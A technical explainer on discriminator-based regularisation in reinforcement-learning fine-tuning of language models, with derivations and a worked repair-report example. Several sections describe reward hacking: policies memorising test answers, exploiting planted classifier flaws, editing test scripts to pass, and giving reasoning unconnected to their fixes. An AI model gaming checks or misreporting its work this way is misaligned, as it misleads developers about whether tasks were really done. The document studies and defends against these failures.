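# Discriminators as regularisers in reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

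## What goes wrong in fine-tuning and what a discriminator adds

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict existing text, then usually fine-tune it on worked examples of the task they care about. Many add a reinforcement learning stage, in which the model writes its own answers, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This stage is good at raising the score but less reliable at improving what the score was meant to measure, and it often narrows the range of answers the model gives.

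One remedy is to add a discriminator, a second network used in generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators. The discriminator learns to distinguish reference outputs, usually written by people, from the outputs of the model being trained. The model receives a reward when the discriminator classifies its output as a reference. The discriminator acts as a regulariser by discouraging outputs that differ recognisably from the references, while a separate reward defines the task.

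### One step of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model in training goes by the name of policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution: given a prompt $x$, it assigns every possible output $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. The task reward $r(x,y)$ is the score for doing the task. It may come from a verifier, meaning an automatic check such as a set of unit tests that passes or fails the output. It may also come from another language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model, a network that someone has trained to predict human ratings. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

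$$J = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so training works from samples. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of $J$ turns into an average over the policy's own outputs:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

An update that follows this formula is a policy gradient step. After an output is sampled, the step moves the parameters in the direction that makes that output more likely, in proportion to the reward.

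Training on raw rewards is noisy. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, training makes even poor outputs slightly more likely, though by less than good ones. Subtracting a baseline from each reward fixes this. The result is called the advantage, and it makes outputs with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) takes the baseline from a group of samples for the same prompt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, sample eight outputs for each of 128 prompts at every step. Suppose two of the eight pass their tests. The mean reward is 0.25, so the two passing outputs get an advantage of +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task reward teaches the policy nothing on that prompt. (The standard version of GRPO also divides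 by the group's standard deviation. Damani and colleagues leave that out.)

The advantage is assigned to the whole output, so every token of a passing program gets the same advantage, including tokens that didn't help it pass. Two passing programs in the same group also get the same advantage, even if one passes by cheating.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward function to gain reward without doing the intended task. Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the $n$-th prime number, and the tests check only $n$ = 1, 5 and 10. A program that stores the answers 2, 11 and 29 for those inputs passes every test but is useless for any other input. If genuine attempts mostly fail, this program gets a large positive advantage whenever it appears in a group, and each update makes the model produce it more often.

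Reinforcement learning can exploit even a tiny flaw in a learned reward. In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) trained a small model to complete Sudoku grids. The reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely the grid was to be valid. They planted 500 invalid grids, all ending in 7 and labelled "valid", among the classifier's million training examples. The classifier still scored 99.3% on held-out data. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, yet fewer than 15% of the grids were valid at any point in training. A generator trained to imitate the same positive examples, including the planted errors, got 74.7% right.

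The researchers built that flaw on purpose, so the result shows what can happen but not how often it does. They also found flaws that nobody had planted. In a dataset of human error annotations for machine translation, annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free, which is reasonable for ellipses that translators chose to write. A translation model trained against a reward learned from those annotations put an ellipsis in more than three quarters of its outputs. Its score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with reference translations, fell.

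Pang and colleagues call this "reward gaming", because "hacking" can also mean tampering with the code that computes the reward. Here "reward hacking" covers both, because a policy gains reward through a flaw whether it memorises the answers or rewrites its own tests.

### Mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when the policy concentrates on a few kinds of output. A model asked for twenty stories about a lighthouse might produce ghost stories, a comedy, and stories about a divorce and a smuggling ring. After training against a judge that scores menace slightly higher than everything else, the model may open nineteen of the twenty with a storm. Each story might deserve its score, so a reader would notice the collapse only by reading all twenty.

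This happens because $J$ is a weighted average of rewards, which is highest when all the weight is on the top-scoring item. $J$ has no term that rewards variety, so if the judge scores storms even slightly higher than anything else, the best achievable policy writes about storms every time.

Variety can also shrink when outputs earn exactly the same reward. In a simple policy with one adjustable score per output and a softmax that turns the scores into probabilities, the gradient for the score of output $y$ is $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - J)$, where $J$ is the expected reward. Suppose two story openings each earn a reward of 1, the policy writes them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, and everything else earns 0. Then $J$ is 0.4, and the gradients for the two openings are 0.18 and 0.06. After one step of size 1, the common opening is about 3.4 times as likely as the rare one, up from 3 times. Outputs in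 a real network share parameters, so the arithmetic won't hold exactly, but the tendency is the same because training samples common outputs more often and therefore reinforces them more often.

An incomplete reward can cause both reward hacking and mode collapse. Reward hacking happens because the reward scores particular outputs incorrectly and optimisation finds those outputs efficiently. Mode collapse can happen even when the reward scores every output correctly, because $r(x,y)$ grades one output at a time and variety is a property of the whole set. A more careful judge or a longer test suite would help with reward hacking but not with mode collapse.

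### The usual restraint

The most popular regulariser as of 2026, according to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is the KL penalty, which subtracts from the expected reward a multiple $\beta$ of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

$$J_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ r(x,y) \big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[ \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \big]$$

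The penalty is zero when the policy and the reference model are identical, and large when the policy often produces text that the reference model would rarely produce.

### The discriminator and the density ratio

The KL penalty ties the policy to another model. A discriminator compares it with the demonstrations themselves, the reference outputs that the policy is meant to resemble. Write $\rho(y \mid x)$ for the distribution that the demonstrations come from. Nobody has a formula for $\rho$, only a pile of samples. The discriminator $D(x,y)$ takes a prompt and an output, and returns the probability that the output is a demonstration and not a policy sample. Developers train it like any other two-class classifier, by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

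$$L(D) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \rho}\big[\log D(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log (1 - D(x,y))\big]$$

The first term is large when $D$ assigns a low probability to a demonstration, and the second is large when $D$ assigns a high probability to a policy sample.

What would a perfect discriminator return? Fix the prompt and look at a single output $y$. The value $D(y)$ enters the loss only through the expression

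$$-\rho(y) \log D(y) - \pi(y) \log(1 - D(y))$$

so the best value can be worked out separately for each output. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ to zero gives $\rho(y)\,(1 - D(y)) = \pi(y)\, D(y)$, and therefore

$$D^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + \pi(y)}$$

The expression is convex in $D(y)$, so this is a minimum. The result goes back to Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, the paper that introduced adversarial training of image generators. Rearranging it gives

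$$\frac{D^*(y)}{1 - D^*(y)} = \frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

The right-hand side is the density ratio, the probability of the output among demonstrations divided by its probability under the policy. If $D^*$ is 0.75, the output is three times as probable among the demonstrations as under the policy. A classifier trained only on labelled examples encodes this ratio even though, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) points out, neither density is explicitly available to it. A language model can compute $\pi(y \mid x)$ for any given text, so in this setting only $\rho$ is missing. The derivation assumes that the classifier trains on equal numbers of both classes. With two policy samples for every demonstration, the odds are half the density ratio.

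If we treat all storm openings in the lighthouse stories as one kind of output, and 5% of human stories and 95% of the policy's stories have one, then $D^*$ for a storm opening is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95), or 0.05. Ghost stories make up 10% of human stories and 0.5% of the policy's, so they get about 0.95. The storm stories score badly because the policy produces too many of them, whatever their individual merits. A fixed per-output reward cannot reflect this, but $D^*$ can because $\pi$ appears in its formula.

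A similar calculation applies to the prime-number cheat. Suppose one demonstration in a thousand contains such a lookup table. While the policy writes them at the same rate, $D^*$ is 0.5 and the discriminator does not penalise them. Once half of the policy's programs are lookup tables, $D^*$ falls to about 0.002. This requires retraining the discriminator as the policy changes, because a discriminator last trained when the policy's rate was one in a thousand would still return 0.5.

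Even an ideal discriminator is limited because the density ratio measures relative frequency, not correctness. A mistake that people often make and the policy rarely makes gets a high $D^*$. A real discriminator also falls short of $D^*$ because it has finite data and may rely on whatever difference is easiest to detect, such as length.

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that if the generator's only goal is to fool the discriminator, its distribution converges to the data distribution and $D^*$ becomes ½ everywhere, given enough capacity and a discriminator that is always optimal. During training, the lowest loss that any discriminator can reach is $\log 4 - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(\rho, \pi)$, where JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. So a discriminator loss near $\log 4$, about 1.39, can mean either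 that the policy's outputs have become indistinguishable from demonstrations or that the discriminator hasn't learned anything yet.

### Why text needs a policy gradient

A 2014-style image generator turns a vector of random noise into pixels through a series of smooth operations, so a small change to one weight slightly changes every pixel and the discriminator's score. Backpropagation can therefore apply the chain rule backwards through the layers, from the discriminator's output through the image to the generator, and find the direction in which to change each generator weight to raise the score.

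In text generation, sampling breaks the chain of derivatives from the discriminator's score to the network's weights. The network computes smooth probabilities over its vocabulary, but the discriminator receives only the one token drawn from them. If the random draw is held fixed and a weight changes slightly, the token nearly always stays the same and occasionally switches to a completely different one. The score is therefore constant except for occasional jumps, so its derivative is either zero or undefined. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem from the discriminator's side. The discriminator's gradient indicates how to change a word slightly, but the dictionary probably has no word that is only slightly different.

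The policy gradient avoids this problem because it never differentiates the reward. It uses the gradient of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is smooth, and treats the reward as a number. The discriminator's score can replace $r(x,y)$ with no other change, just as a test result could.

Backpropagation through the discriminator gives an image generator a direction of change for every pixel, while a language model trained by reinforcement learning gets only one score for a whole text. Yu and colleagues recovered some of the missing detail by sampling several completions from each token onward and averaging the discriminator's scores for them. This requires a lot of sampling, so GRPO instead compares whole outputs within a group.

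### From whole reward to restraint

For most of its history in reinforcement learning, the discriminator supplied the whole reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), trained control policies this way from recordings of an expert. (In GAIL's objective, as the survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) writes it, $D$ is high for the policy's samples rather than the expert's, and the policy tries to make it low.) SeqGAN did the same for text, but the text generators that followed it often did worse than models trained by plain imitation of the data. Wu, Li and Yu (2021), in *TextGAIL*, got better results by starting from pretrained language models, with GPT-2 as the policy and RoBERTa as the discriminator. Human raters preferred its outputs to those of an ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-2 on two tasks with a prompt, and showed no significant preference on two tasks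 without one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling*, replaced both the human raters and the reward model with a discriminator, a method they call RLGAF, and tried it on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. Damani and colleagues add two systems from 2025: GAD, which distils a proprietary model without access to its internal scores, and RARO, which trains a reasoning model against a critic, without a task-specific verifier.

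All of these methods imitate the dataset, which limits how well the policy can perform. If a third of the human bug fixes in the dataset fail their tests, a policy that matches the dataset perfectly will also fail a third of the time. A developer who has a usable task reward can train the policy to do better than the dataset, and use the discriminator only to influence how the policy earns that reward. The policy then no longer ends up at $\rho$ in general, because the reward and the discriminator push it towards different distributions, and the result depends on how the developer combines them.

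Character animation combined a discriminator with a task reward before language modelling did. In *AMP*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021) trained physically simulated characters with a simple task reward, such as forward progress through an obstacle course, plus a style reward from a discriminator that had learned to tell recorded motion clips from the character's own movements. They called this discriminator an adversarial motion prior. In 2022, Pang and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for text as a possible remedy for reward gaming, because they had found the KL penalty hard to tune. The penalty had been on during the translation runs that filled up with ellipses, and in another translation experiment even a large coefficient left the outputs repetitive. They suggested alternating policy updates with updates to a discriminator that separates generated texts from references. They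 accepted that adversarial training alone rarely yields a good text generator, and hypothesised only that a discriminator could weed out bad outputs that are easy to identify, which they did not test.

Two later studies tested the idea in fine-tuning, on different kinds of model. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, used a music model that plays chords under a live melody. When reinforcement learning optimises harmonic fit alone, the model drifts towards a few safe, repeated chords. Their method, GAPT, adds the reward from a chord-sequence discriminator to the task reward, and they report more varied accompaniment both in simulation and in sessions with expert musicians.

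Damani and colleagues developed VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), a method for language models that multiplies the task reward by the discriminator's probability that the output is human, so an output that fails the task gets no reward however human it looks. They tested it on bug fixing, story writing and an arithmetic puzzle whose tests the model can edit, and report outputs closer to the demonstrations with little or no loss in task performance.

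## Choosing what the discriminator sees and what it learns from

The formula $D^* = \rho/(\rho + \pi)$ takes both distributions as given, but a developer has to decide which texts count as demonstrations, how much of each text the discriminator receives, whether it also receives the prompt, and which policy samples to compare with the demonstrations. Each decision changes the density ratio that the discriminator estimates, and therefore which outputs earn a reward.

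### The demonstrations

The two central studies used 15,000 to 25,000 demonstrations per task. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used about 200,000 for GAD, in which a small chat model learns to imitate a larger one.

| Task | Demonstrations | What the discriminator reads |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing, language model (Damani and colleagues) | 22,000 human fixes to competitive-programming submissions | Problem statement, buggy program, fixed program |
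| Story writing, language model (Damani and colleagues) | 25,000 Reddit stories with high comment scores | A description of the story, written by another model |
| Arithmetic puzzle, language model (Damani and colleagues) | 15,000 puzzles with answers by o4-mini, an OpenAI model | The submitted files |
| Live accompaniment, music model (Wu and colleagues) | About 23,000 pairs of melody and chords | Chords only |
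| General chat, language model (Chi and colleagues) | 200,000 answers by GPT-5-Chat | Prompt and full answer |

Each of these studies reports a single dataset size, so they don't show the minimum number of demonstrations needed. Damani and colleagues leave settings with limited demonstrations to future work. Text can rarely be augmented as easily as music, which Wu and colleagues transposed at random by up to six semitones in either direction, giving up to thirteen versions of each piece.

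A high $D$ means only that an output resembles the demonstrations, whether a person or a model wrote them. On the arithmetic puzzle, the discriminator rewards outputs that look like o4-mini's. That would be the goal in distillation, but a developer who wants human-sounding prose and uses demonstrations from a model would get a policy with that model's habits.

A difference in source can also mislead the discriminator. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, warn that a classifier trained on demonstrations against model samples may learn only where a text came from. Typing errors in the human texts could be enough to separate the two classes. They instead fine-tune a model on the demonstrations and use its samples as the positive class, so that both classes come from language models. The positives then inherit the fine-tuned model's faults. In the story task of Damani and colleagues,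 the fine-tuned model wrote stories that lost coherence and fell into loops, so its samples would have made poor positives.

Human demonstrations may also need different discriminator settings from synthetic ones. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) compared the two on simulated door-opening and hammering tasks. Regularising the discriminator helped more with human demonstrations, which suggests that a discriminator overfits more easily to human quirks. The best discriminator inputs also differed. These were control tasks rather than text, but the results are a reason not to assume that a set-up tuned on synthetic demonstrations will work as well on human ones.

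Demonstrations can themselves contain bad behaviour. In the puzzle task, 10% of the o4-mini answers cheat by editing the tests. By the same arithmetic as for the prime-number lookup tables, a cheating answer would score 0.91 when 1% of the policy's answers cheat and 0.17 when half do. An ideal discriminator would therefore encourage cheating until 10% of the policy's answers cheated, and discourage it above that rate.

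Damani and colleagues' policy ended up cheating about 1% of the time, so their discriminator did better than this calculation predicts. One possible reason is that they also train it on stored samples from earlier in training, when the policy cheated more, but they don't report testing this. It would be unwise to rely on getting the same result. Searching the demonstrations for known cheats and removing them takes little work, and lowers the rate of cheating at which the discriminator starts to penalise it.

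### The feature map

A feature map $\phi$ reduces an output $y$ to the part or description $z = \phi(y)$ that the discriminator reads. The discriminator then compares the distributions of $z$:

$$\rho(z \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,\phi(y)=z} \rho(y \mid x), \qquad \pi(z \mid x) = \sum_{y:\,\phi(y)=z} \pi(y \mid x)$$

The ideal score has the same form as before, with $z$ in place of $y$. Two outputs with the same $z$ get the same score, however much they differ in other ways.

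For bug fixing, Damani and colleagues delete the reasoning that the policy writes before its answer. The human fixes come without reasoning, so a discriminator given the policy's reasoning would use it to identify every policy sample, and $D$ would be close to zero for the policy's good and bad fixes alike.

In the arithmetic puzzle, the policy must return two files, a solution and the test script, and the map keeps only those. The policy can cheat by editing the test script, so a map that kept only the solution file would hide the edit from the discriminator.

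For stories, the choice of what to show the discriminator is less obvious. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, describes each story in up to three sentences under each of five headings: plot and structure, characterisation, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. The discriminator reads this description instead of the story.

Damani and colleagues compared this map with one that passes the whole story through unchanged. The discriminator given raw stories relied heavily on their length. The length of the policy's stories swung widely during training, and the task reward was lower than with descriptions. When the policy's stories were shorter than human ones, the discriminator probably learned to classify long stories as human. The policy would then have lengthened its stories until they were longer than human ones, and the updated discriminator would have learned the opposite.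 The descriptions still carry some information about length, because Gemini is prompted to assess verbosity, but "repetitive" is a much cruder signal than a word count.

This comparison covers one task and two maps, and the evidence is a set of training curves. Raw text can work on other tasks. GAD's discriminator reads full chat answers, and Chi and colleagues report stable training, with eight times as many demonstrations as the story task had. But they chose among saved checkpoints partly by whether the answers had an acceptable length, and their 14-billion-parameter model averaged 439 tokens on the main test set, compared with 329 for GPT-5-Chat.

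Robotics researchers had encountered the same problem earlier. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) found that, with few expert recordings and image inputs, discriminators relied on features irrelevant to the task, which hurt the robot's performance. Its remedy is to constrain the discriminator with data, so nobody has to list the irrelevant features. A feature map, by contrast, requires the developer to know in advance which properties matter.

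The discriminator does not restrain anything that the feature map removes. In bug fixing, the map deletes the reasoning. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token, so training still changes the reasoning, but only according to whether the final program passes and looks human. Damani and colleagues used no KL penalty on bug fixing or the puzzle, so no other term restrained the reasoning.

In one of the paper's sample outputs, the policy's reasoning is only loosely connected to its fix. The buggy program stores the result of a sort call that returns nothing, and it uses a caret where Python needs a double asterisk for powers. The policy corrects both errors with a minimal edit, but its reasoning mentions only a possible problem with the sorting or the arrangement of the elements. The fix would earn full marks for correctness and a good discriminator score, neither of which depends on whether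 the reasoning explains it.

This freedom is sometimes useful. On the puzzle, the policy learned to try many more candidate expressions before answering, which a discriminator that was given the reasoning might have discouraged. But a developer who needs reasoning that people can follow will have to constrain it separately, for example with a KL penalty or with demonstrations that include reasoning.

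Using a language model as the map adds another weakness. In the story task, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite both judged the stories during training and wrote the descriptions. A passage that misleads it when it judges a story might also mislead it when it describes one, so the task reward and the discriminator are not fully independent checks. Damani and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.5, to evaluate the finished policy, which protects the evaluation from this problem but does not protect the training.

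### Whether the discriminator also reads the prompt

In bug fixing, the discriminator needs the prompt, which contains the buggy program. A human fix is typically a small change to that program, and the discriminator can't identify a small change without the original.

GAPT's discriminator receives the chords but not the melody, which serves as the prompt. A discriminator that doesn't receive the prompt compares the distribution of human outputs averaged over prompts, $\rho(y) = \sum_x p(x)\,\rho(y \mid x)$, with the same average for the policy. If a policy randomly shuffled the human answers so that each prompt got an answer to a different one, the two averages would be identical and $D^*$ would be ½ everywhere, even though none of the answers fitted their prompts. The task reward therefore has to penalise poor fit, as GAPT's reward for harmonic fit does.

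Wu and colleagues tested both versions on their music model. In the table below, harmony is the share of time steps at which the melody note belongs to the current chord. Diversity is the Vendi score, roughly the effective number of distinct chord patterns. The unseen dataset, Wikifonia, was not used to train the chord model.

| What the discriminator reads | Harmony, test set | Diversity, test set | Harmony, unseen dataset | Diversity, unseen dataset |
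|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Chords only | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Melody and chords | 0.467 | 23.5 | 0.443 | 10.1 |

Showing the discriminator the melody as well as the chords lost about half of the diversity gain on the test set and pushed harmony slightly below the level without any discriminator. Chance could explain part of the 0.030 drop in harmony, because the chords-only version had a standard deviation of 0.017 in test-set harmony across three training seeds, and the melody version has no reported spread. The diversity gap on the unseen dataset is more convincing, at 1.2 against a standard deviation of about 0.3.

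Wu and colleagues hypothesise that a discriminator with access to both parts can more easily memorise particular training pairs, which weakens its signal. They did not test this directly, but their data make it plausible. They draw 30% of their training examples from POP909, which has only about 730 training pieces, so the same pairs recur often. Damani and colleagues make a single pass through their data, which gives the discriminator less opportunity to memorise them.

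One ablation on a music model isn't enough to establish whether a language model's discriminator should see the prompt. A reasonable default is to include the prompt when the property worth copying is a relation between prompt and output, such as edit size. Leaving it out is worth trying when the task reward already checks that relation and there is little data.

### Which policy samples to use

Policy samples serve as the negatives, the examples that the discriminator learns to score low. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, treat their selection as a design choice in its own right. For the pairwise loss that GAD uses, they show that the ideal score is

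$$\log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the distribution of the demonstrations, $q$ is whatever distribution the negatives come from, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Any filter on the negatives changes $q$, and with it the reward.

Damani and colleagues have eight policy samples per prompt but only one demonstration. If all eight went into the discriminator's batch, an output equally common in both distributions would score 1/9 instead of 1/2. They therefore balance the batches by picking one of the eight at random for each prompt.

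Chi and colleagues keep all eight samples and pair each with the same demonstration. Their loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(s(y_{\text{demo}}) - s(y))$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Every pair contains one output of each class, so the imbalance disappears. On a 3-billion-parameter chat model, this loss did slightly better than cross-entropy, 48.9 against 47.9 on GPT-4o's ratings of the main test set. Its drawback is that the score still includes the unknown constant $c(x)$, which cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean but not when a developer multiplies the score by a pass-or-fail result, as VARL does.

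**Verifier filtering.** Damani and colleagues train the discriminator only on policy samples that pass the verifier. Failing samples get no reward in VARL anyway, so training the discriminator to recognise them would waste its capacity on obvious errors.

Filtering also widens the gap between the scores of passing programs that resemble human fixes and those that don't. Suppose 90% of human bug fixes are small edits and 10% are rewrites. Half of the policy's programs pass. Small edits make up 20% of the passing programs and all of the failing ones, which is 60% of the policy's programs overall. An unfiltered discriminator would therefore score small edits at 0.6 and rewrites at 0.2. A filtered discriminator, which compares human fixes with passing programs only, would score small edits at 0.82 and rewrites at 0.11. Among the programs that can earn a reward, a small edit would then score about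 seven times as high as a rewrite, instead of three times.

Programs that pass by cheating stay in the training data, which is necessary if the discriminator is to learn to recognise them.

**Matching prompts.** Filtering would introduce a bias if the demonstrations came from all prompts but the negatives came only from prompts the policy can solve. With equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, and pass rates of 80% and 10%, easy prompts would supply eight in nine negatives but only half of the demonstrations. A discriminator given the prompt could then score every output at 0.36 on easy prompts and 0.82 on hard ones, without looking at the output. The VARL algorithm avoids this by taking each demonstration from the same prompt as a passing sample.

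### Starting weights and label smoothing

Damani and colleagues initialise the discriminator from the same language model as the policy and add a classification layer. Chi and colleagues do the same, with a layer that outputs a single score after the last token. A pretrained model can already process code and prose, so it only has to learn the difference between the discriminator's two classes from the demonstrations.

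A bigger discriminator didn't help GAD. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter policy with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the policy's test score from 48.9 to 47.8, and pairing a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter discriminator changed it from 50.8 to 50.5. Copying weights into the discriminator wasn't enough on its own, however. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's preliminary training, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 49.0, no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers.

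Label smoothing replaces the classifier's targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. Wu and colleagues use it with a strength of 0.1 to reduce overfitting in their music discriminator. In the standard two-class form, that means aiming for 0.95 on demonstrations and 0.05 on policy samples. Repeating the earlier derivation with these targets gives

$$D_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{0.95\,\rho + 0.05\,\pi}{\rho + \pi} = 0.05 + 0.9\,D^*$$

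Smoothing keeps the ideal score between 0.05 and 0.95 without changing the ranking of outputs. If the discriminator has memorised a demonstration, raising its score above 0.95 does not reduce the loss. Wu and colleagues did not test smoothing separately, so the size of its effect is unknown.

### A worked specification

Suppose a rail company wants a language model to turn a technician's dictated notes into a repair report. An automatic check passes a report if it contains every part number and measurement from the notes, and no others. The model could pass by listing the numbers and adding one stock sentence, so the company adds a discriminator. The company has 16,000 old reports, each with the notes it was written from.

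The developer runs the check on the old reports and keeps the 14,500 that pass, since the discriminator will only score passing reports. The developer then reads 200 of them and finds four that are bare lists of numbers. At that rate, the policy could produce lists in up to 2% of its reports without the discriminator penalising it, so the developer searches for the pattern and deletes about 290 reports. Holding out another 1,000 leaves roughly 13,200 demonstrations.

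The feature map removes the policy's reasoning. It also removes headers, dates and signatures, which would make the archive reports easy to identify. It keeps the full body of the report because a list of numbers would appear there. It replaces each number with a placeholder so that the discriminator can't memorise reports by their serial numbers. With the numbers hidden, the discriminator would miss a brake-pressure reading attached to the wrong valve. The check would miss it too, because it only tests for the presence of each number. The developer therefore tightens the check to require each measurement to appear in the same sentence as its part number.

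The developer needs to test length separately by fitting a simple classifier on word count alone, using old reports and samples from the policy. If word count separates the two well, the discriminator will probably rely on it too, and short descriptions may be a safer input than the full body.

The developer leaves the notes out of the first discriminator's input, because the check already compares them with the report and 13,200 pairs are few enough for the discriminator to memorise. It will therefore miss a report that omits a burning smell the technician mentioned in the notes. The developer then trains a second discriminator with the notes included, and compares its accuracy on the training pairs with its accuracy on the held-out pairs. If the two accuracies are close, the second discriminator is the better choice.

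Both versions start from the fine-tuned policy's weights with a classification layer added, and use targets of 0.95 and 0.05. At each step the policy writes eight reports for each of 128 sets of notes. If 90 of those sets have at least one passing report, the discriminator trains on one randomly chosen passing report and the technician's own report for each of the 90, which makes 180 examples. It doesn't train on the other 38 sets at that step.

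Before starting reinforcement learning, the developer trains the discriminator on samples from the initial policy and reads the fifty passing reports it scores lowest. If these reports share little except a way of writing dates in the body text, the feature map should remove those dates as well. If most of them are lists of numbers or repeat the same stock sentence, the discriminator is detecting what the company wanted it to detect.

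## Turning the discriminator's score into a reward

A trained discriminator returns a probability $D$. The developer can use $D$ directly as the reward in the policy gradient or first apply a function $g$ to it. Damani and colleagues compare four choices of $g$. All four rise with $D$, so they rank outputs identically, but they differ in how much larger the reward is for a high-scoring output than for a low-scoring one, and in whether the reward can fall below zero or grow without limit.

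### The four transformations

Write $u = \rho/\pi$ for the density ratio. An ideal discriminator returns $D^* = u/(1+u)$, so its odds, $D^*/(1-D^*)$, are equal to $u$, and each reward becomes a simple function of $u$. (With a feature map, $\rho$ and $\pi$ are the distributions of the features, and nothing else changes.)

| Reward $g(D)$ | In terms of $u$ | Divergence | Can it be negative? | Upper limit |
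|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | $\log u$ | Reverse KL | Yes, without limit | None |
| Softplus of the log-odds, $\log\left(1+\frac{D}{1-D}\right)$ | $\log(1+u)$ | One-sided Jensen-Shannon | No | None |
| Square root of the odds, $\sqrt{\frac{D}{1-D}}$ | $\sqrt{u}$ | Squared Hellinger | No | None |
| $D$ itself | $\frac{u}{1+u}$ | Vincze–Le Cam | No | 1 |

The divergences come from averaging each reward over the policy's own outputs. For the log-odds the average is

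$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\rho(y)}{\pi(y)} = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \rho)$$

People call this divergence "reverse" because it weights outputs by how often the policy produces them, whereas ordinary imitation of a dataset weights them by how often they occur in the data. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) showed that AIRL, an earlier imitation method for simulated control, minimises the same quantity.

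For the softplus, let $m = \frac{1}{2}(\rho + \pi)$ be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then

$$\sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)+\rho(y)}{\pi(y)} = \log 2 - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, m)$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, m)$. Only one of them appears here, hence "one-sided".

The square root gives $\sum_y \sqrt{\pi(y)\rho(y)} = 1 - H^2$, where $H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. And $D$ itself gives

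$$\sum_y \frac{\rho(y)\,\pi(y)}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_y \frac{(\rho(y)-\pi(y))^2}{\rho(y)+\pi(y)}$$

The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which lies between 0 and 2, so the average reward lies between 0 and ½.

Damani and colleagues prefer $D$ because it is the only one of the four that is never negative and also has an upper limit. They want to ensure that a correct answer never gets a lower reward than a wrong one and that no single sample can dominate an update. The limit matters most when the discriminator is very confident. At $D = 0.9999$, the log-odds and the softplus both give about 9.2 and the square root gives 100, while $D$ gives just under 1. Their experiments use only $D$, so the case for it rests on this algebra.

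GAPT, the music method, uses the reward $-\log(1-D)$, which Wu and colleagues took from GAIL. It looks different from everything in the table but is the softplus option:

$$\log\left(1+\frac{D}{1-D}\right) = \log\frac{1}{1-D} = -\log(1-D)$$

The identity holds for any value of $D$, whether or not the discriminator is ideal. The reward has no upper limit in principle, but GAPT's label smoothing roughly caps it, because an ideal discriminator's score then stays between 0.05 and 0.95, which keeps the reward between 0.05 and 3.0.

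### An example with two styles

Suppose people write half the time in style A and half in style B, while the policy writes in style A 90% of the time. The density ratio is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556 for A and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B. An ideal discriminator returns 0.5/1.4 = 0.357 for A and 0.5/0.6 = 0.833 for B.

| Reward | Style A | Style B | Policy's average | Average if the policy matched people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
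| Log-odds | −0.588 | 1.609 | −0.368 | 0 |
| Softplus | 0.442 | 1.792 | 0.577 | 0.693 |
| Square root | 0.745 | 2.236 | 0.894 | 1 |
| $D$ | 0.357 | 0.833 | 0.405 | 0.5 |

All four rewards are higher for style B, which the policy underuses, and under all four the average reward would rise if the policy used the two styles equally. Only the log-odds reward penalises the policy for writing in style A, even though humans write in that style too.

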